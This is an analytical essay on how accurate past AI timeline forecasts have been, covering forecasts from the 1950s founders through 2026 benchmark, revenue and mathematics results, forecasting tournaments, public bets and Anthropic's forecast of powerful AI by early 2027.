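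People with long timelines face a version of the same charge. Convergence Analysis mentions "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Two sets of forecasts don't fit this rule. Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away in 2020 but only 18 years away two years later, and the wait that AI researchers predicted in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

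An honest forecaster's median can drift later each year that AGI doesn't arrive, so a receding date doesn't prove bad faith. A series of confident deadlines for the same milestone, each replaced by another after it passed, would count against a company leader. Musk's record on self-driving cars seems to fit that pattern. Amodei and Altman have so far made too few statements, about milestones that differ too much, to tell whether their records do.

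## How accurate have past timeline forecasts been?

AI researchers began predicting human-level machines in the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. People usually cite these early failed predictions as a warning against optimism. More recent forecasts have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The founders' predictions

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects old AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level, and no computer took the title until Deep Blue in 1997, 40 years after the talk.

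In his most quoted prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original text and found that Simon had also said people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or dealing with others face to face. This makes his view of the job market less extreme, but his technical prediction was still wrong.

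Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a letter of protest. The article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed.

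In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would bring about explosive progress in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

AI's founders were more optimistic than their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50 years. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so only the largest group can still be right.

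AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with six public statements from before 1980, all of which gave timelines of less than 30 years. AI Impacts suggests two reasons why published predictions lean early: optimists are more likely to become experts in the field, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Judging the early field by its famous quotations therefore makes its forecasts look worse than they were.

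### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years.

The predicted dates clustered between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). One popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

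That last conclusion, which people still repeat, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one option. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

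Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differ, though the data are very sparse. People outside the field gave much later dates, and AGI researchers' dates were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. These differences don't show which group was more accurate.

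Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set with the 15 predictions that had already failed. The predicted waits for AI followed much the same pattern in both, so they suspected that newer predictions had the same flaws. AI Impacts found a selection bias in this argument. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year sets and one of the 30-year sets. Short waits are overrepresented among the failures, even though the way people made predictions never changed. If the failures look just like the whole set, the way people made predictions must have changed.

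Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits until AGI. Forecasters may have ignored decades of evidence, but as the example of a constant yearly chance showed, a person can also honestly expect the same wait every year until AGI arrives. Many of the predictions can still come true. The median predicted date is in the 2030s in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same data.

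### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Critics sometimes say that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly looked up everyone who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and found that each had chosen a date around their own seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data.

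Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

If the law held, age and waiting time would also have a strong negative correlation, because a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. In *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, Armstrong allows that 50-year-olds may be slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but calls the effect very weak.

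Many people predict that AI will arrive before they expect to die, but this is little evidence about their motives, since it is true of any 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years. AI Impacts notes that the Maes-Garreau law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which would save a person's life more directly than human-level AI would. For AI itself, the data are evidence against wishful thinking being a major influence on predicted dates.

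### What 421 people expected of 2025

Forecasts for a year ahead are easier to score because many of them can be checked at the same time. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Most of the 421 volunteers who replied were early in their careers. Epoch AI analysed the results. The last column of the table shows how often people's 80% intervals contained the outcome.

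| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
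| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Revenue is annualised, meaning the latest rate of sales multiplied up to a full year.)

The benchmark forecasts were good. They were least accurate for Cybench, partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Forecasters also seem to have overreacted when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

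Revenue was much harder to predict. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was months out of date; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains less than half of the $14 billion shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

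OpenAI also raised its official risk ratings for its models in all three areas the forecasters considered. They had put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who expected HLMI later scored slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

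### How far behind is *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so its predictions can be checked against what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July, they raised the figure to about 75%.

The single figure hides a wide spread:

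- The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario.
- METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path through the original forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

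The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research, at 17% of the predicted pace. In the comments on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that he and Lifland had concluded AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. The later growth was similar to what they had predicted, but from a lower starting point, so the grade does not mean that AI's contribution grew only 17% as fast as expected.

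The overall grade also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the items. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered this method worse. Some grades also changed quickly. Valuations were moving at 44% of the predicted pace in the February grading but were roughly on schedule a few months later.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave somewhat later dates because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

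A pace of 75% doesn't show that the forecast behind the scenario was too optimistic. The scenario described the most likely course of events, and Kokotajlo's most likely date comes before his median. Forecasters with this kind of distribution should expect events to move more slowly than their most likely scenario more often than not.

### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups, including his own. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was usually more optimistic about AI progress than its other members.

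| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
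| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated progress, while company leaders mostly expected slightly too much. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

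Todd expected to wait roughly four years for progress on FrontierMath that took 13 months. The AI Digest's volunteers did much better with an earlier deadline, as their median prediction of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Most of those volunteers had short timelines, so the finding that almost everyone underestimated AI depends partly on who took part.

Todd traces errors in his early 2025 forecasts to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held, so extending it would have been more accurate. Extending the recent trend also beat individual forecasters in the 2022 risk tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

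He also misinterpreted low scores. Early progress on a hard benchmark tends to multiply the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first rise as a gain of two points will expect 10% to become 12%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

### The researchers' forecast for mathematics

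AI researchers have predicted some milestones too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. They expected that by 2026 AI would write simple Python programs and answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. It did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. But they also expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, and AI to beat the best *Angry Birds* players by 2020. Neither had happened by the time of the comparison.

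The surveyed researchers' largest known error so far is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The previous year's survey had put this 27 years away, or around 2050, so the forecast had moved later shortly before it turned out to be too late already.

In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and bet that many more such solutions would soon follow.

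A table in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) credits an internal Claude model and OpenAI's Astra with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) attributes the November 20 proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) expect people to remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

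The median researcher had expected the Navier–Stokes solution to take about 30 years, and it took 21 months. A median date alone doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought such an early solution was. If the median researcher gave a solution the same chance every year until the problem was solved, the chance of one within 21 months was about 4%. An onlooker who had trusted that forecaster and a rival equally, and whose rival forecaster had given a 40% chance, should now put ten times as much weight on the rival.

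Few people predicted such a solution. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025, as one of the few exceptions. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala had considered the same gap in 2012. They wrote that people can predict progress fairly well when it takes hard work and money, but not when it depends on new insights, as solving the Riemann hypothesis does. They argued that a forecast based on steady growth in computing power needs a reason to think AI requires no further insights. The results of 2026 complicate this distinction, since companies that kept improving their models obtained proofs that nobody knew how to predict.

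Epoch AI keeps a list of 49 open research problems in mathematics, chosen to test AI, and most were still unsolved in the autumn of 2026. AI had solved ten, five alone and five with people. The ten included two of the nine problems ranked as major advances or breakthroughs.

### Revenue, deals and promises

Forecasts about the economy and companies underestimated change less consistently than forecasts about AI's abilities did. AI companies' revenue exceeded most predictions. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and the AI Digest's volunteers expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

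Promises from people in the industry have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site counts four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
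- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site selects the most prominent predictions, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. The predictions also missed by different amounts. In the autumn of 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI produced nearly all the code at many companies, so Amodei's prediction was about a year too early, while Hinton's was already five years overdue by then.

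Sceptics do well on this kind of question. Marcus graded his own 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 and counted 16 as correct. By his account, agents remained unreliable that year and few AI companies made a profit. Much of his case concerned products and profits, so his score doesn't conflict with his mistake about mathematics.

The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half. The latest year was one of the worst, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. As Lee points out, the report counts a prediction as a hit only if every condition in it comes true, so a prediction with several parts can easily end up as partly right.

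The report's accuracy has varied considerably by subject. In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partial successes, those about products and company behaviour scored 75% and those about research 63%. Predictions about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, though there were only four of each. According to the report, most of its misses were wrong about timing, not direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

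A score of 48% is also hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Benaich and colleagues mostly choose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who predicted each year that nothing unusual would happen could get a higher score with less informative predictions.

### Where calibration can be measured

Only the AI Digest survey has enough stated probabilities and settled questions for even a rough test of calibration. Across its five benchmarks, forecasters gave 684 usable 80% intervals, and about 81% of them contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. Adding the questions on revenue and public concern lowers the figure to 77%.

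However, these hundreds of intervals cover only seven outcomes. The almost fivefold growth in revenue surprised many people at once, so the survey is closer to seven tests of calibration than to 900. Intervals were also optional, and the minority who gave them may have been the more careful forecasters.

The other records contain too little information to judge calibration. Three of Todd's five outcomes fell within his intervals, but five is too few to tell bad calibration from bad luck. The State of AI Report gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether its predictions were overconfident. *AI 2027* gives a single story, and the researchers gave a single date, 2054.

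Such records can still show whether forecasts tend to err in one direction. About half of all outcomes should exceed an unbiased median forecast. In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven did. Five or more would do so by chance about 23% of the time even if the questions were independent, so this is no real sign of bias. In Todd's comparison, every outcome exceeded the forecasts beside it, except for his own forecast of a six-hour time horizon, which had not yet been resolved. This suggests a clear tendency to forecast too low, though the outcomes amount to fewer than six separate tests because they all depend on the same models.

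## Why has the track record not settled who is right?

People with short timelines can point to many forecasts that AI progress has exceeded. But nearly all of those forecasts were about benchmarks, revenue or particular problems over the next few years, and the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. A good near-term record would help settle it if accurate near-term forecasters also tended to agree about the distant future, which the Forecasting Research Institute has tested.

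### The first answers from the 2022 tournament

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first batch of questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, and by mid-2025 it knew the answers to 38. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

AI did much better than either superforecasters or experts had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

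| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

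The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, and in AI that happened to be right.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

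The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the participants' accuracy gave no clear reason to prefer the higher or the lower estimates.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term questions. Scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, which makes real correlations look weaker. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-term views would appear as 0.15. In addition, the study measured views about catastrophe, not AGI dates.

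A bigger problem is that a forecaster can score well on near-term questions by expecting the world to carry on much as before, but people with short and long timelines disagree about how long it will do so. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

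Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical questions. The tournament's planners knew that long-term forecasts would be hard to test. Three months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the field had "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

### Ten results from one trend

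AI has often beaten expectations, and together these results could be strong evidence for short timelines if they were independent. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of reaching a certain benchmark score this year if the short-timeline view is right, and a 50% chance if the long-timeline view is right. If AI reaches the score, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and someone who thought the two views equally likely should now be 62% confident in short timelines. Ten independent results like this would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 110, which would raise that person's confidence to 99%.

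But benchmark results are rarely independent, because one new model can raise ten scores at once. In the extreme case, whether all ten rise or none does depends on whether a single trend continues. The ratio then stays at 1.6, just as ten forecasts copied from one analysis count as one.

Suppose, more realistically, that AI has a 95% chance of reaching each score if the trend continues and a 20% chance if it stalls. The short-timeline view gives the trend an 80% chance of continuing, and the long-timeline view gives it 40%. The chance of reaching any single score is still 80% on the short-timeline view and 50% on the long-timeline view, but further results add much less evidence about which view is right.

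| Results so far | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a shared trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 110 | 2.0 |

If the scores all depend on a shared trend, reaching them can only show that the trend continued. That was twice as likely on the short-timeline view as on the opposing view, so the results can favor the short-timeline view by at most 2 to 1, however many scores AI reaches.

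The tournament's AI results have the same weakness. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour. But multiplying them treats the outcomes as independent, and better language models were behind all four. If any AI that could win gold at the Olympiad would also reach the other three scores, the four results together favour the experts by no more than the Olympiad result alone, a factor of 3.7.

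Even that figure compares forecasts about benchmarks. It says little about the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to saturate benchmarks anyway.

### Which questions count, and when?

People on either side can cite the 2025 study. Someone who counts only the four AI results will conclude that the experts did better, while someone who counts all 38 questions will call it a tie. Both choices are defensible, because the AI results are closest to the subject and the full set is a broader test of judgement, but people can choose between them after seeing the scores.

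The choice of trend matters just as much. Extending METR's time horizon gives a very different forecast for 2035 than extending GDP growth, even though both follow the rule that did so well in the tournament.

AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, and each year that passes without AGI provides little evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster's median is 4 years away and another's is 24, and each assumes that the chance of AGI arriving, if it hasn't already, stays constant from year to year. One year without AGI favours the later forecast by a likelihood ratio of 1.16. After four years, when the first forecaster's median date has passed, the ratio is still only 1.8. If AGI does arrive within the four years, the ratio is 4.6 in favour of the earlier forecast.

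That would be useful evidence, but a single outcome couldn't show whether either forecaster had been right about the rest of the curve, such as the chance that AGI would take 50 years.

The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't, as both groups expect.

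### Public bets

A bet makes both sides agree on the question, the deadline and the judges before anyone knows the answer. In one of the oldest bets about AI, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity the winner names.

Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gives the rules of the bet. Three judges each exchange text messages with a computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

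The bet is still open. In October 2025, Metaculus users who answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. But the rules are already dated, because they define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. A strict reading could exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot.

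Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a broader test in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024). They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-standard books and making Nobel-standard discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

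At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. Marcus should accept if he thinks AI's chance is below 91%, so we can infer little about his timeline from the odds. Both men also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity, and neither loses money by being wrong.

Marcus and Brundage's bet is also still open, and they give the judges broad discretion. The judges have to decide whether each task was feasible at modest cost, even if nobody had tried it. They may also have to decide whether AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 count as "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", and how much people contributed to them. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he later wrote that none had.

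People with long timelines have offered bets as well. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds to anyone with short timelines. According to the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the two would win if no more than one of a list of events happened by January 1, 2026. The list included AI scoring above 80% on every MMLU task, AI scoring above 90% on MATH, and a company using $1 billion worth of hardware for one training run.

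Before the deadline, Barnett wrote on Manifold that his side would very probably lose the bet. He said that his timelines had been too long, and that he hadn't realised existing trends would make his side lose unless progress slowed a lot. The second mistake makes the bet a weaker test of timelines, because someone who expected those trends to continue but thought AGI was decades away could consistently have refused it.

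Some offers to bet are not accepted. In 2022, Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a bet about AGI, and supporters increased the pool to $500,000, but Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that Musk had not replied.

A refusal to bet is hard to interpret, because a person can sincerely expect AGI soon and still have good reason to decline. Suppose someone is 80% sure of AGI by 2030 but expects money to be worth only a tenth as much to them afterwards, because AI will have made everyone rich or because they may be dead. In an even bet of $1,000, their expected gain is worth $80 in today's terms (80% of $100), and their expected loss is $200 (20% of $1,000). They should refuse unless they are more than about 91% sure.

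Paying the believer in advance solves part of the problem. The sceptic pays $1,000 now, and the believer repays $2,000, plus interest, if 2030 ends without AGI. The believer can spend the money while it is still useful, so accepting the bet makes sense if they think the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is above 50%. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to have the money in 2030, and both have to agree on whether AGI has arrived.

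### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

A larger test is due soon. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected, in late 2026 or early 2027, "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt set out what would show that the forecast was wrong. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to automate three things completely or almost completely:

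- AI research and development
- the remote work in scientific research and development at any one company, in most relevant fields
- most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backwards, compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to see what 2026 would have to look like.

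| Date | What AI does for an AI company's engineers |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Makes them 1.8 times as fast; usually completes tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Makes them almost 3 times as fast; usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Makes them about 5 times as fast; usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | Automates all AI research and development |
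| March 2027 | Reaches "powerful AI" |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the first row, but progress was faster in some ways. He had relied on a trend in which METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in the spring. In the compressed timeline, AI could usually complete huge software projects with easily checked results by about October or November. Greenblatt reported in April that it could often do so already.

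AI seems to be well behind the compressed timeline on messier work. By September, it was supposed to complete 90% of engineering tasks that take a few weeks, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take only a few hours. The two figures are for different companies and mixes of tasks, but the gap is very large.

Greenblatt wrote in advance that if progress fell between his forecast and Anthropic's, he would move to earlier dates and Anthropic should probably move to later ones. The same evidence could therefore bring them closer together, because they had expected different things from 2026. Greenblatt did move to earlier dates in April.

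How much a missed forecast should count against Anthropic depends on how confident it was, and its statements differ. In a blog post, Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027, but in its formal submission it wrote only that such AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A miss would favour Greenblatt's 6% by about 1.9 to 1 if Anthropic meant a 50% chance, but by only 1.25 to 1 if it meant 25%. Success would favour Anthropic much more strongly, by about 8 to 1 or 4 to 1 respectively.

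Outsiders may also struggle to judge the result. Greenblatt thinks employees of AI companies could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated their research, but a company might not release its best system straight away. The redactions in METR's November report show how little of the evidence outsiders might see.

If Anthropic's forecast proved wrong, that would also do little to support very long timelines. Greenblatt thought AI at least as capable as the forecast described was very unlikely by Anthropic's date, but more likely than not within ten years. If such AI arrived in December 2027, the forecast would be false, but the arrival would still count heavily against anyone who had put nearly all their probability after 2040.
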